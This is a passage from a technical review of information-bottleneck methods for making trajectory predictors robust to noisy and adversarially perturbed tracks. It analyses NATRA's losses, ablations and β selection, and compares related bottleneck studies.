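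They also tested CaDeT on tracks distorted by an attack that searches for the small position errors that harm the forecast most. The average error rose by 0.140 m for CaDeT (from 0.701 to 0.841 m) and by 0.167 m for Forecast-MAE, another recent predictor (from 0.712 to 0.879 m). The reported sensitivities, 0.087 and 0.153 m, are smaller than these rises, so they cannot be right if they follow the stated formula. CaDeT's average error rose by 16% less than Forecast-MAE's, whereas the reported sensitivities suggest a reduction of 43%. When both predictors had only half of the training data, the difference was much larger, with average error rising by 0.159 m for CaDeT and 0.416 m for Forecast-MAE.

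## Compressing the observed track itself

The conditional bottleneck does not cover the target agent's own track, so noise in that track can still affect the forecast. Li and colleagues instead put the bottleneck in front of the whole predictor. In their method, NATRA, a denoising network takes the noisy observed positions and outputs a cleaned track with the same number of positions. At test time the predictor receives only the cleaned track, which serves as the representation T. Because T has the format of an ordinary track, the denoiser can be placed in front of almost any predictor.

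### The four losses

The first loss is an information bottleneck, where X is the noisy track, T the cleaned track and Y the true future. The penalty weight β, which Li and colleagues call α, is 0.01. MINE estimates the information about the future, and CLUB, with a second network that learns p(t|x), estimates the information about the input. (The printed formula multiplies only the first of CLUB's two averages by the weight, apparently because of a missing bracket.)

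The denoiser adds no random noise, so the true I(X;T) is infinite and training can only reduce CLUB's estimate of it. Suppose the second network models T as a Gaussian with the correct mean and a fixed variance v. The estimate then equals the variance of the cleaned tracks across scenes, divided by v. Both removing sensor noise and shrinking the tracks lower this variance. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 m across scenes and sensor noise of 0.2 m, removing all the noise lowers the variance from 1.04 m² to 1 m². Shrinking every track by 2% lowers it by about the same amount. Li and colleagues do not specify how they model T, and shrinking would not lower the estimate in this way if the model also learned v. But their plots show that when the information loss is the only loss used in training, the cleaned tracks lose the shape of a walk.

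The second loss, masked reconstruction, prevents this. It sets two of the eight observed positions to zero, runs the denoiser on the rest, and penalises the distance between the denoiser's output at the two masked positions and the sensor's measurements there. A shrunken or distorted track is penalised because it would miss those measurements.

The third is the usual prediction loss, the distance from the true future to the best of the K predicted paths. NATRA computes it twice, once with the cleaned track as the predictor's input and once with the raw noisy track. Call the two distances d_clean and d_noisy. The fourth loss, the ranking loss, is

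max(0, d_clean − d_noisy + 0.05),

which is zero only if the cleaned track gives a better forecast than the raw one by a margin of 0.05. The predictor could also satisfy it by getting worse on raw tracks, but the prediction loss makes that unprofitable. The complete loss is

prediction + 0.01 · ranking + reconstruction + 0.01 · information,

so an increase in d_noisy costs a hundred times as much in the prediction loss as it saves in the ranking loss. The compression term is part of the information loss and has a total weight of only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

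At test time only the denoiser and the predictor run, without masks or random draws. Li and colleagues report that adding the denoiser to the predictor EqMotion increases the time per forecast from 73 to 83 milliseconds.

### Results with matching noise

Li and colleagues trained and tested every method on noisy tracks, so their main results do not involve a mismatch between clean training data and noisy test data. They used two pedestrian predictors, GraphTern and EqMotion, and one vehicle predictor, HiVT. ETH/UCY has five pedestrian scenes, and each network trains on four and is tested on the fifth. The Stanford Drone Dataset contains overhead views of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles on a campus. The vehicle data come from the first version of Argoverse, where the predictor observes two seconds of motion and predicts the next three.

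Two standard filters serve as baselines. The moving average replaces each position with a weighted average of itself and earlier positions, with weights that decline exponentially for older positions. The wavelet filter splits the track into slow and fast components and shrinks the fast ones towards zero. The table gives minADE over 20 paths for the pedestrian predictors and six for HiVT.

| Data and predictor | Noise level | No filter | Moving average | Wavelet | NATRA |
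|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY, GraphTern (m) | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| ETH/UCY, GraphTern (m) | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| ETH/UCY, EqMotion (m) | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ETH/UCY, EqMotion (m) | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Stanford, GraphTern (pixels) | 0.4 | 13.74 | 13.21 | 12.98 | 12.35 |
| Stanford, EqMotion (pixels) | 0.4 | 13.46 | 12.79 | 12.38 | 11.92 |
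| Argoverse, HiVT (m) | 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

(For the moving average with EqMotion at level 0.4, the paper prints an average of 0.43 m, but its five scenes average 0.40 m.)

NATRA has the lowest error in every row, and on ETH/UCY it beats or equals both filters in each of the five scenes, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. GraphTern has an error of 0.24 m when trained and tested on clean tracks, so noise at level 0.4 adds 0.27 m. NATRA removes about 40% of this increase, and the wavelet filter removes about a quarter. Replacing GraphTern with EqMotion, without any denoising, gives an error of 0.42 m, nearly as good as GraphTern with NATRA.

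The comparison somewhat favours NATRA, because Li and colleagues searched for its best loss weights and number of masked positions but kept the filters' settings fixed. The wavelet threshold was 0.2 at both noise levels, whereas a common rule that sets it in proportion to the noise gives about 0.8 for eight positions with noise of 0.4.

The units of the noise are also unclear outside ETH/UCY. On the Stanford data, a noise level of 0.4 raises EqMotion's error from 8.08 to 13.46 pixels, even though the network trained on the same noise. Noise of 0.4 pixels is very unlikely to have that large an effect, so the coordinates were probably rescaled first. On Argoverse, a level of 4 is very unlikely to mean 4 m. A straight line fitted through 20 positions with that much noise would miss the last future position by about 6 m in each coordinate, whereas plain HiVT has a minFDE of 1.48 m.

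NATRA also had the lowest error with other kinds of noise. For EqMotion on the Stanford data, it lowered minADE from 14.05 to 12.22 pixels with Poisson noise, from 14.66 to 12.96 with a mixture of Gaussian and Poisson noise, and from 17.48 to 15.66 when random factors between 0.95 and 1 multiplied the positions. In each case, the networks were trained on the same kind of noise used in the test. "Noise-agnostic", the phrase behind the method's name, therefore means that the method needs no redesign for a new kind of noise, not that a trained network can handle noise absent from its training.

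For a test without artificial noise, Li and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to every observed track and kept the 10% that deviated most from it. On these tracks, NATRA lowered GraphTern's minADE on ETH/UCY from 0.48 to 0.42 m, while each of the two filters lowered it to 0.45 m. But a pedestrian who stops or turns abruptly also deviates from a smooth curve, so the selection probably includes much difficult real motion as well as measurement error.

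Cleaning the tracks first does not help every predictor. *ObsBridge* (Wang, Liang et al., 2026) compares pedestrian predictors on tracks extracted from simulated first-person video, with and without an earlier correction network called CoFE. CoFE lowered SGNet's average minADE from 1.00 to 0.82 m, but the error of MoFlow, a newer and more accurate predictor, rose slightly from 0.67 to 0.69 m.

### The compression term in the ablation

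These results are for NATRA as a whole. To find out what each part contributes, Li and colleagues added the losses one at a time to plain GraphTern at noise level 0.4.

| Version | ETH/UCY minADE (m) | Stanford minADE (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GraphTern | 0.51 | 13.74 |
| + retain information about the future | 0.48 | 13.36 |
| + penalise information about the input | 0.47 | 13.21 |
| + masked reconstruction | 0.42 | 12.74 |
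| + ranking | 0.40 | 12.35 |
| Moving average, for comparison | 0.47 | 13.21 |
| Wavelet filter, for comparison | 0.44 | 12.98 |

The compression term accounts for 0.01 of the 0.11 m improvement on ETH/UCY and 0.15 of the 1.39 pixel improvement on the Stanford data, about a tenth in each case. The two information terms together only match the moving average on both datasets, and the wavelet filter does better than either. NATRA outperforms the wavelet filter only when it also uses masked reconstruction.

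Plain GraphTern has no denoiser, so the first step adds three transformer layers as well as the information term, and either could account for the 0.03 m difference. The information term is also largely redundant, because minimising the prediction loss already raises a lower bound on the information about the future.

The last step, adding the ranking loss, probably also combines two changes. It nearly doubled the training time with EqMotion, from 619 to 1,119 seconds, because the predictor has to process the raw track too. The versions without ranking seem to skip this second pass and the prediction loss on raw tracks. If so, part of the final 0.02 m may come from training the predictor on two versions of each track.

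The ablation lacks a version in which the denoiser learns to output the clean past, which is available because the noise is synthetic. Wang and colleagues train their recovery network this way, on first-person data with matching clean tracks. They also give the predictor the raw observations along with the recovered track, because similar recovered tracks can come from good or poor measurements. NATRA's predictor does not have that information at test time.

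### Reconstruction and compression pull against each other

Masked reconstruction contributes more than any other step on both datasets, although it seems to work against the bottleneck. The compression term penalises information that the cleaned track keeps about the noisy one, while the reconstruction loss trains the denoiser to reproduce noisy positions.

The mask largely resolves this. The denoiser cannot see the hidden position, so it cannot copy the error in it. Batson and Royer (2019) worked out the consequences in *Noise2Self*. Write s for the clean value at a hidden position, x for the noisy measurement and f for the reconstruction from the other positions. If the noise averages zero and is independent between positions, then

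average of ‖f − x‖² = average of ‖f − s‖² + average of ‖x − s‖².

The last term is the variance of the noise, which training cannot change, so minimising the distance to the noisy measurement also minimises the distance to the clean position. The best reconstruction is therefore the average clean position given the visible positions. For the pedestrian walking in a straight line, this means estimating the level and slope of the line from the six visible positions and ignoring the scatter around it.

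The reconstruction loss thus rewards keeping the signal, the part of the track that the positions have in common. The compression term penalises keeping either signal or noise, so it opposes the reconstruction loss on the signal. Reconstruction has a weight of 1 and compression a weight of 0.0001, so reconstruction should usually outweigh compression.

However, Batson and Royer's result covers only hidden positions, and the denoiser receives all eight positions at test time. A denoiser that filled in hidden positions correctly but copied every visible one would have a perfect reconstruction loss and remove no noise at test time. *Noise2Void* (Krull, Buchholz and Jug, 2018), a similar method for images, makes this harder by replacing each hidden pixel with the value of a random nearby pixel, so that hidden pixels are difficult to distinguish from visible ones. NATRA sets hidden positions to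 zero, which may make them easy to recognise. The compression term could help because it penalises copying, as does the prediction loss if the predictor cannot filter out the copied noise itself.

Li and colleagues tested *Noise2Void* as a separate denoiser for EqMotion on the Stanford data. It lowered minADE from 13.46 to 12.46 pixels, while NATRA lowered it to 11.92. Masked prediction without any information terms therefore achieved about two thirds of NATRA's improvement, roughly as much as the wavelet filter did.

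In another test, EqMotion was trained on clean tracks and frozen, and then only the denoiser was trained. This gave 12.19 pixels, more than four fifths of the full improvement. The denoiser evidently produces tracks clean enough for a predictor that has never been trained on noisy tracks.

### Evidence from the weight sweep

The ablation may understate the compression term's contribution, because it adds that term before reconstruction, which is meant to preserve the track's shape. Li and colleagues also varied β in the full method, using GraphTern on the Stanford data.

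| β | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minADE (pixels) | 13.31 | 12.35 | 13.86 | 14.98 |

With β at 0.1 or more, the error is higher than plain GraphTern's. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the error by 0.96 pixels, more than six times the improvement that the ablation attributes to the whole compression term. Taken at face value, this means reconstruction and ranking help much more when combined with the right amount of compression. Running the complete method with β at zero would test this directly, but the sweep stops at 0.001.

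Chance could also explain the 0.15 pixels that the ablation attributes to compression, since Li and colleagues report a single number for each setting, with no variation between random seeds. Their sweep of the ranking weight suggests that this variation may be larger than 0.15 pixels. Lowering the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the error from 12.35 to 12.67 pixels. According to the printed formulas, the gradient of the ranking loss, when it is active, is the gradient of d_clean minus that of d_noisy. The two halves of the prediction loss, which would otherwise each have a weight of 1, are therefore weighted 1.01 and 0.99 at the higher setting and 1.001 and 0.999 at the lower one. If the code follows the formulas, such a small change should have little systematic effect, and the 0.32-pixel difference probably reflects variation between training runs.

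On ETH/UCY, the 0.01 m for compression is the difference between two rounded averages, so the unrounded difference could be close to zero or close to 0.02 m. By comparison, the minADE of BeTop with the conditional bottleneck had a standard deviation of 0.023 m across Jost and colleagues' seeds, although on a different task and with larger errors.

The best setting in the sweeps has the same error, 12.35 pixels, as NATRA in the main comparison. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have chosen the weights on the test data, which makes the chosen values look better than they would on new data. The same applies to the number of masked positions, where two gave 12.35 pixels, one gave 12.77 and three gave 13.11. The complete method's 1.39-pixel gain over plain GraphTern still stands, but the contribution of compression is uncertain.

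### Clean tracks and unfamiliar noise

NATRA barely changes the error on clean tracks when it is also trained on clean tracks. EqMotion's minADE on the Stanford data was 8.08 pixels without NATRA and 8.11 with it, and GraphTern's on ETH/UCY was 0.24 m with or without it. The two filters raised the errors slightly. Li and colleagues did not train NATRA on noisy tracks and then test it on clean ones, which a car with a good view of the road would often supply. They also did not train it on clean tracks and test it on noisy ones.

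Two of their experiments used different noise in training and testing. The table compares these results with those from matching noise, again as minADE in pixels for EqMotion on the Stanford data.

| Training noise | Test noise | No filter | Wavelet | NATRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.2 | Gaussian, 0.2 | 10.62 | 10.36 | 10.06 |
| Gaussian, 0.4 | Gaussian, 0.2 | 11.47 | 10.86 | 10.72 |
| Poisson, 0.4 | Poisson, 0.4 | 14.05 | 12.95 | 12.22 |
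| Gaussian, 0.4 | Poisson, 0.4 | 15.03 | 14.40 | 14.26 |

NATRA still has the lowest error when the noise is unfamiliar, but its lead over the wavelet filter shrinks to 0.14 pixels in both cases. When trained on the wrong noise, it is also slightly worse than plain EqMotion trained on the right noise. Poisson noise is a severe test because it is never negative and so shifts every position in the same direction, by 0.4 on average. A denoiser trained on noise that averages zero is not trained to correct such a shift. The random part of Poisson noise is also stronger, with a standard deviation of 0.63.

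Forecasts depend most on the recent positions in a track, so noise there does more harm. GraphTern's error was 10.12 pixels with noise on only the first four positions and 12.14 with noise on only the last four. NATRA lowered these errors to 9.46 and 10.77, so it helped more when the noise was on the last four.

NATRA's advantage over the filters also depends on clean futures in the training data. When Li and colleagues added noise to all the training futures as well, NATRA's error was 14.92 pixels, hardly better than plain EqMotion at 14.96 and worse than the wavelet filter at 14.76. The wavelet filter was still ahead when a quarter of the futures were clean, and NATRA narrowly overtook it when half were. A team that trains on raw tracker output could therefore expect little from the method.

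### A reimplementation on real tracker output

Masked reconstruction relies on tracking errors being independent, but Da Silva Martins and colleagues point out that real errors tend to persist over time. If a tracker places a pedestrian 0.3 m too far left for three seconds, the visible positions all share the error, and the best reconstruction of a hidden position will reproduce it.

Li and colleagues have not published their code, so Da Silva Martins and colleagues reimplemented NATRA from the paper and tested it on tracks that a real pedestrian tracker produced from street video. The table gives minADE over 20 paths, in metres, for three predictors.

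| Method | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on clean tracks | 1.57 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a Kalman filter at test time | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| NATRA reimplementation | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Training on simulated tracking errors | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The NATRA reimplementation did better than a Kalman filter, which estimates position and velocity from a simple motion model, but training on simulated errors that persist over time did better still. The predictors trained on those errors also received an estimate of how uncertain each position was. Da Silva Martins and colleagues do not specify what noise the reimplementation was trained on. If it was independent noise, part of the gap may come from that choice rather than from the method. The original implementation might also perform better than the reimplementation.

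## What compression costs in accuracy

An information penalty can discard useful information along with the noise. The conditional bottleneck, for example, made LAformer less sensitive to noise but also less accurate. How much accuracy a predictor loses depends largely on the penalty weight β, which designers have to choose by trial and error.

### Too little and too much compression

A network with a very small β behaves much like an ordinary one. When β is very large, the code is the same for every scene, so the decoder can only output K fixed paths that suit the average scene.

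The accuracy lost in such a collapse depends on where the bottleneck is. If it covers only the surrounding agents, the predictor can still use the target's own track, so it loses roughly the accuracy those agents contribute, about 8 cm for LAformer. If the bottleneck is in front of the whole predictor, as in NATRA, a collapse would leave nothing to base a forecast on.

Both failures can be detected from the size of the penalty. A value near zero means the code has collapsed, and a value close to that of a network trained with β = 0 means the penalty has had no effect. Knowing β alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

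### The same β under different estimators

Yu and colleagues, whose Cauchy–Schwarz estimator was mentioned earlier, made the most systematic comparison of bottlenecks for regression. They trained networks on six datasets, none involving trajectories, and chose for each method a range of β that covered its whole trade-off between compression and accuracy.

| Method | Range of β | Most accurate β on the six datasets |
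|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| Nonlinear (pairwise bound) | 0.01 to 1 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.001 to 10 | 0.001 to 0.05 |

The β ranges for the variational and nonlinear bottlenecks don't overlap. A β of 0.01 is at the mild end for the nonlinear bottleneck but ten times the upper limit for the variational one. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty is on a third scale, because Yu and colleagues normalise it between 0 and 1. It is therefore impossible to tell from the weights alone whether NATRA, with its β of 0.01 and the CLUB estimator, compresses more or less than the predictors of Jost and colleagues.

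Even with one estimator, the best β varies between datasets. For the nonlinear bottleneck it was 0.00001 for forecasting air pollution and 0.05 for forecasting bike rentals, a factor of 5,000. Much of this may come from the scale of the errors. As explained earlier, the weight has to be divided by 2s² to give the true β when the loss is plain squared error. If we take s to be the typical error of the unpenalised network, 0.025 for pollution and 0.428 for bikes, the two weights become 0.008 and 0.14, a factor of 17. (This assumes that the training loss used the same units as the reported errors.)

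### Error at 50% compression

To compare the methods, Yu and colleagues defined the compression ratio as

r = 1 − I(X;T) at the chosen β / I(X;T) at β = 0.

The table gives the root-mean-square error without compression and at r = 50% for three of the datasets. The first task is to predict the logarithm of house prices in California. In the second, a recurrent network forecasts the next day's air pollution in Beijing from the past four days, which makes it the closest of the three to trajectory prediction. The third is to estimate the rotation angle, in degrees, of an image of a handwritten digit.

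| Method | Housing | Air pollution | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.258 → 0.347 | 0.025 → 0.038 | 4.35 → 5.36 |
| Nonlinear | 0.258 → 0.267 | 0.025 → 0.034 | 4.35 → 4.10 |
| Nonlinear, squared penalty | 0.258 → 0.293 | 0.025 → 0.028 | 4.35 → 4.26 |
| HSIC | 0.258 → 0.371 | 0.025 → 0.031 | 4.35 → 4.57 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.251 → 0.245 | 0.022 → 0.027 | 4.17 → 3.93 |

On the housing data, the error rose by 34% with the variational bottleneck and by 3% with the nonlinear one. It fell slightly with the Cauchy–Schwarz version, but the drop was about 1.3 standard errors over five runs, so it could be chance. On the pollution data, the error rose with every method, by 12% to 52%.

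On the rotated digits, the nonlinear and Cauchy–Schwarz bottlenecks lowered the error by about 6%, far more than the variation between runs. The large image-recognition network used for this task was trained on only 5,000 images, so it probably overfitted, and compression can reduce overfitting. The nonlinear bottleneck also lowered the error on the other image task, estimating age from faces, but raised it on all four datasets without images. Compression may improve accuracy less in a trajectory predictor trained on hundreds of thousands of scenes.

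The Cauchy–Schwarz method starts from a lower error because it also replaces squared error with a prediction loss that encourages similar outputs for similar inputs. In a smaller experiment on predicting age from brain scans, that loss alone lowered the mean absolute error from 0.079 to 0.067, and adding compression left it at 0.067.

The percentages are not strictly comparable between methods, because Yu and colleagues measured I(X;T) with each method's own estimator. The variational penalty can fall when a network only rescales its code. For example, if a coordinate's mean varies between inputs with variance 15 and its noise has variance 1, shrinking the whole code by 30%, noise included, roughly halves the penalty, but the code still carries 2 bits. Fifty per cent compression can therefore remove a lot of information with one method and little or none with another.

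Lighter compression reduced accuracy much less. With the most accurate positive β, the nonlinear and Cauchy–Schwarz bottlenecks had lower errors than their own uncompressed networks on all six datasets, while the variational bottleneck did so on three. These results are probably a little optimistic. Yu and colleagues say they tuned on validation data, but the splits they describe include a validation set only for housing. In four of the 36 combinations of method and dataset, the error listed as the best is higher than the error at 50% compression, so very small differences in these results mean little.

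### Errors under attack

Yu and colleagues also used the network's gradient to shift each input slightly in the direction that increases the error. The shift was 1/255 for images and 0.1 for the datasets without images, whose inputs were scaled to between 0 and 1. The next table gives the errors before and after this attack for networks with the β that gave the highest accuracy.

| Method | Housing | Air pollution | Rotated digits |
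|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.257 → 0.706 | 0.024 → 0.432 | 5.21 → 6.75 |
| Nonlinear | 0.251 → 0.641 | 0.021 → 0.381 | 3.93 → 5.58 |
| HSIC | 0.254 → 0.651 | 0.029 → 0.311 | 4.69 → 5.79 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 0.244 → 0.635 | 0.020 → 0.278 | 3.77 → 5.02 |

After the attack, the Cauchy–Schwarz bottleneck had the lowest error on every dataset. With a stronger, five-step attack, it again had the lowest error on every dataset except housing, where its error was 0.755 and the nonlinear bottleneck's was 0.732.

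A low error under attack doesn't always mean low sensitivity to the attack. On the housing data, the attack raised the error by 0.39 for both the nonlinear and the Cauchy–Schwarz bottleneck, so Cauchy–Schwarz already had its small advantage before the attack. On the rotated digits, the attack raised the error least with HSIC, by 1.1 degrees, but HSIC still had a higher error under attack than Cauchy–Schwarz because it started from a higher error.

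The main attack results and the appendix's tests with larger shifts compare bottlenecks only with each other, not with an unpenalised network, so any of these bottlenecks could be more or less robust than ordinary training. Yu and colleagues also didn't test a network trained with the Cauchy–Schwarz prediction loss alone, so the compression term may have contributed little to that method's lead. They chose β for accuracy on clean inputs, so the tests provide little evidence about the effect of strong compression on robustness.

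### Small networks for spatial-temporal forecasting

In *Information Bottleneck-guided MLPs for Robust Spatial-temporal Forecasting*, Chen, Pang and colleagues (2025) use a bottleneck to make a small network more robust to noise in data recorded at many places over time. Graph networks cope well with this noise but are slow, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks, are fast but more easily disturbed by it. Chen and colleagues train an MLP with a bottleneck objective designed for such data and add knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns partly from the outputs of another network. They report a better balance of robustness and speed than the leading graph networks and other MLPs achieve.

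This gain suggests that a forecaster with a bottleneck can still be competitive. But it comes from a whole training method, so it does not isolate the effect of compression on accuracy.

"Noise" also has different meanings in this field. *EasyST* (2024), which likewise combines distillation with a bottleneck in an MLP, addresses errors in the teacher network's predictions and shifts in the data distribution. Both differ from random error in a measured position.

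### When many values of β give the same code

Researchers normally choose β by training networks with different values and comparing the results. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that this method can fail when the input completely determines the target.

Let F(r) be the most information a code can contain about the target if it contains r nats about the input. The standard objective selects the point where the slope of F equals β, because up to that point each extra nat about the input can add more than β nats about the target. Suppose the target is a label that the input determines, such as which digit an image contains. Up to the entropy of the label, H(Y), every nat about the input can also be a nat about the label, so the slope is 1. Beyond that, the code already contains all the information about the label,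 so the slope is 0. Every β between 0 and 1 therefore leads to the same corner of the curve, where the code contains only the label. At β = 1, all points on the sloping part are equally good, and above 1 a constant code is best.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, sweeping β produced only three kinds of code. With β = 0, the code kept about 8 nats of information about the image. With small positive values, it kept about 2.3 nats, enough to identify which of the ten digits the image showed. From about β = 0.45, the code was constant and kept no information. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute this early collapse, at 0.45 instead of 1, to practical details of the training. No value of β gave a code that kept an intermediate amount, such as 1 nat.

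Their remedy is to square the penalty and minimise

−I(Y;T) + β I(X;T)².

Each extra nat now adds 2βr to the penalty, an amount that increases with r. On the sloping part of the curve, this increase equals the benefit at r = 1/(2β), so a β of 0.5 should leave 1 nat and a β of 0.25 should leave 2. In the experiment, increasing β gave codes with ten, six, three and then one cluster of digits. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) extends this to other penalties that rise ever more steeply. One of them, which Yu and colleagues also tested, is β exp(η(I(X;T) − r\*)), where r\* is a target amount of information. On the sloping part, it leaves r\* − ln(βη)/η nats. With η = 10, changing β by a factor of ten moves the result by only 0.23 nats, so the designer in effect chooses the amount of information by setting r\*.

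The squared penalty makes more codes reachable but doesn't make them better. Any code optimal under the standard objective is also optimal under the squared one, with a different β. The differences between the nonlinear bottleneck and its squared version at 50% compression must therefore come from training and estimation.

A code on the bottleneck curve may also be useless as a filter. Kolchinsky and colleagues give the example of a code that contains the correct label with some probability and is otherwise blank. This code is optimal by the bottleneck's standard, although it compresses only by dropping the label at random. The crude alternative to LAformer's bottleneck, which ignores all surrounding agents in a random half of the scenes, works similarly.

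These proofs cover only targets with finitely many values. Traffic is also less predictable than labels, which makes the curve bend more gradually. But each training scene normally appears once, with one recorded future, so within the training set the input determines the target. The Gaussian calculation showed the same problem for a continuous target. When the future was perfectly predictable, the exact objective gave the same response for every β below 1. A sweep over β may therefore have long stretches where nothing changes, followed by a sudden drop. Plotting the errors against the measured penalty instead of β helps, as does trying more values of β wherever the penalty jumps.

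### A proposed limit on capability and robustness

If accuracy and robustness were bound to conflict, even the best choice of β would involve a sacrifice. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, argues for such a limit in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Let A\* be an expert's action, A the model's action on the input X, and Ã its action on the perturbed input X̃ = X + δ. Then

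I(A\*;A) + I(A;Ã) − I(A;δ) ≤ H(A\*) + I(X;X̃).

Tai calls the first term capability and the next two robustness. The inequality also holds for a trajectory predictor if we round its paths to a fixed precision, such as a centimetre. The proof shows separately that capability is at most H(A\*) and robustness is at most I(X;X̃), then adds the two limits, so it does not establish that a model must lose robustness when it gains capability. In the pedestrian example, the fitted line is as accurate as the two-point rule on clean tracks and much less sensitive to noise.

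The limit is also very loose for robots, where Tai estimates the two terms on the right-hand side at about 26 and 5,000 nats. Tracks contain far less information than images. For eight positions whose coordinates each have a signal-to-noise ratio of 25, I(X;X̃) is at most 26 nats. But a tighter limit would still be the sum of two separate limits.

Tai's robustness measure is also poorly suited to paths. If a perturbation moved every forecast 5 m to the left, I(A;Ã) would not change, although all the forecasts would be wrong. The bound therefore does not help in choosing β.

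### Choosing β with noisy validation tracks

*Statistically Valid Information Bottleneck via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* points out that researchers usually tune bottlenecks by rules of thumb, which don't guarantee that the result meets the intended constraints. For a trajectory predictor, the most important constraint is on error on clean inputs, because a car often has a good view of the road.

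1. Set aside validation and test scenes from recordings that are not in the training data. Make noisy copies of their tracks, preferably with errors like those of the real tracker, and use the same copies for every network.
2. Train networks with β = 0 and with a range of positive values, spaced by factors of about three. Use several random seeds for each. The network with β = 0 should have the same extra layers as the others, so that only the penalty differs.
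3. Rule out every β whose average clean error on the validation scenes exceeds that of β = 0 by more than a fixed limit, such as 2%.
4. Among the remaining values, including zero, choose the one with the lowest noisy error.
5. On the test scenes, report the clean and noisy errors for the chosen β and for β = 0, with the variation between seeds, the penalty in nats, and whether the code was in sampled or mean mode.

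Step 4 uses error on noisy inputs because selecting for low sensitivity alone would favour a collapsed code. The limit in step 3 need not reduce robustness much. In the one-coordinate Gaussian example, allowing the error on the original sensor to rise by 5% achieves almost three quarters of the possible reduction in squared error on the noisier sensor.

Separate test scenes matter because the lowest of several noisy errors is partly due to luck. Suppose the error varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 cm, about what BeTop's was with the bottleneck, and someone compares eight values of β with five seeds each. Even if β had no effect, the best of the eight averages would be about 1.3 cm below the true error. That is larger than the improvements in clean error Jost and colleagues found for QEANet and MTR.

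## Random noise and worst-case perturbations

Noisy validation tracks show how well a predictor handles random errors. An attacker can instead choose the errors, for example by driving a car along a carefully planned path near a self-driving one. A predictor may tolerate random noise well and still fail badly on a chosen error of the same size.

### The worst direction

Suppose a forecast is a weighted sum of d inputs with weight vector w, and the inputs contain an error δ of length r. The error then moves the forecast by w·δ. If δ points in a random direction, on average only 1/d of its squared length lies along w, and the rest has no effect. The typical movement is therefore

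r‖w‖ / √d.

If δ points exactly along w, the movement is r‖w‖, which is √d times as much. This factor is 2.8 for the eight positions in the pedestrian example, but 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers.

For the pedestrian, noise of 0.2 m on each of the eight positions has a typical total length of 0.57 m. The table compares its effect on one coordinate of the forecast with the effect of the worst error of the same length.

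| Rule | Random noise | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Last two positions | 3.5 m | 10.0 m |
| Line through all eight | 0.48 m | 1.4 m |

For the two-point rule, the worst error moves the last position 0.42 m forward and the one before it 0.38 m back, which makes the track visibly jagged. For the fitted line, the weights rise steadily from −1.17 for the first position to 1.42 for the last, and the worst error rises in the same way. The resulting track is perfectly straight and looks like someone walking about a fifth faster. A bottleneck was supposed to help by discarding scatter around the line, which accounts for three quarters of the squared length of random noise on average but none of this error.

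With a single weighted sum, the sensitivities to random noise and to worst-case perturbations always differ by the same factor, so one could calculate the worst case from a noise test. This is not true with several outputs. Suppose a predictor passes ten independent input directions to ten separate outputs at full strength, and a bottleneck removes nine of them. The squared error from random noise falls by 90%, but an attacker who uses only the remaining direction can move the forecast as far as before. The output of a nonlinear network can also change sharply in small regions that random noise rarely reaches. If one perturbation in 10,000 shifts the forecast by 20 m, this adds only 2 mm to the average shift.

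### Early results on images

Most evidence on bottlenecks and adversarial attacks comes from image classification. Typical attacks use the network's own gradient to choose the perturbation, like those Yu and colleagues ran on regression networks. The fast gradient sign attack takes a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the image within a permitted distance of the original. A restart repeats the search from another random starting point.

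Alemi and colleagues attacked their variational bottleneck with the fast gradient sign method and with an optimiser that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. On handwritten digits, the optimiser reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero, while the bottleneck networks did much better over a broad range of β. They attributed this to the encoder mapping each image to a spread of codes instead of a single point, which makes it harder for small changes to pass through the bottleneck. However, networks with β close to zero, where the compression penalty has almost no effect, also resisted the attack surprisingly well. They attributed this part of the benefit to the mathematical form of the encoder and decoder.

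Alemi and colleagues also tried to make networks label 30 photographs of other things as "soccer ball". This always worked with two ordinary networks but only 17 times with the bottleneck network, for which the average change to the image was three to seven times as large. Even so, all 30 attacks made the bottleneck network misclassify the photograph. The researchers call this "partial" robustness.

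### The conditional entropy bottleneck

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) proposes a penalty on I(X;T|Y), the information that the code keeps about the input beyond what the label Y provides. The conditional bottleneck for surrounding agents has a similar name but conditions on part of the input instead. If the information terms are computed exactly, a weight of γ on this penalty is equivalent to an ordinary bottleneck with β = γ/(1 + γ). In practice, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) differs in its prior, which has a separate learned centre for the codes of each class, so the penalty doesn't push different classes together.

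Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, tested CEB on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. One is Gaussian noise at five strengths, which is the closest these experiments come to noisy tracks. The networks had noise in their codes during training but ran in mean mode at test time. The table gives classification errors without and with CEB. Augmentation here means training on images altered by a preset collection of operations.

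| Network | Clean images | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% → 22.8% | 67.3% → 59.6% |
| ResNet50, augmentation | 22.5% → 21.9% | 50.7% → 48.0% |
| ResNet152 | 22.4% → 21.6% | 62.5% → 55.3% |
| ResNet152, augmentation | 20.7% → 19.9% | 43.7% → 41.2% |

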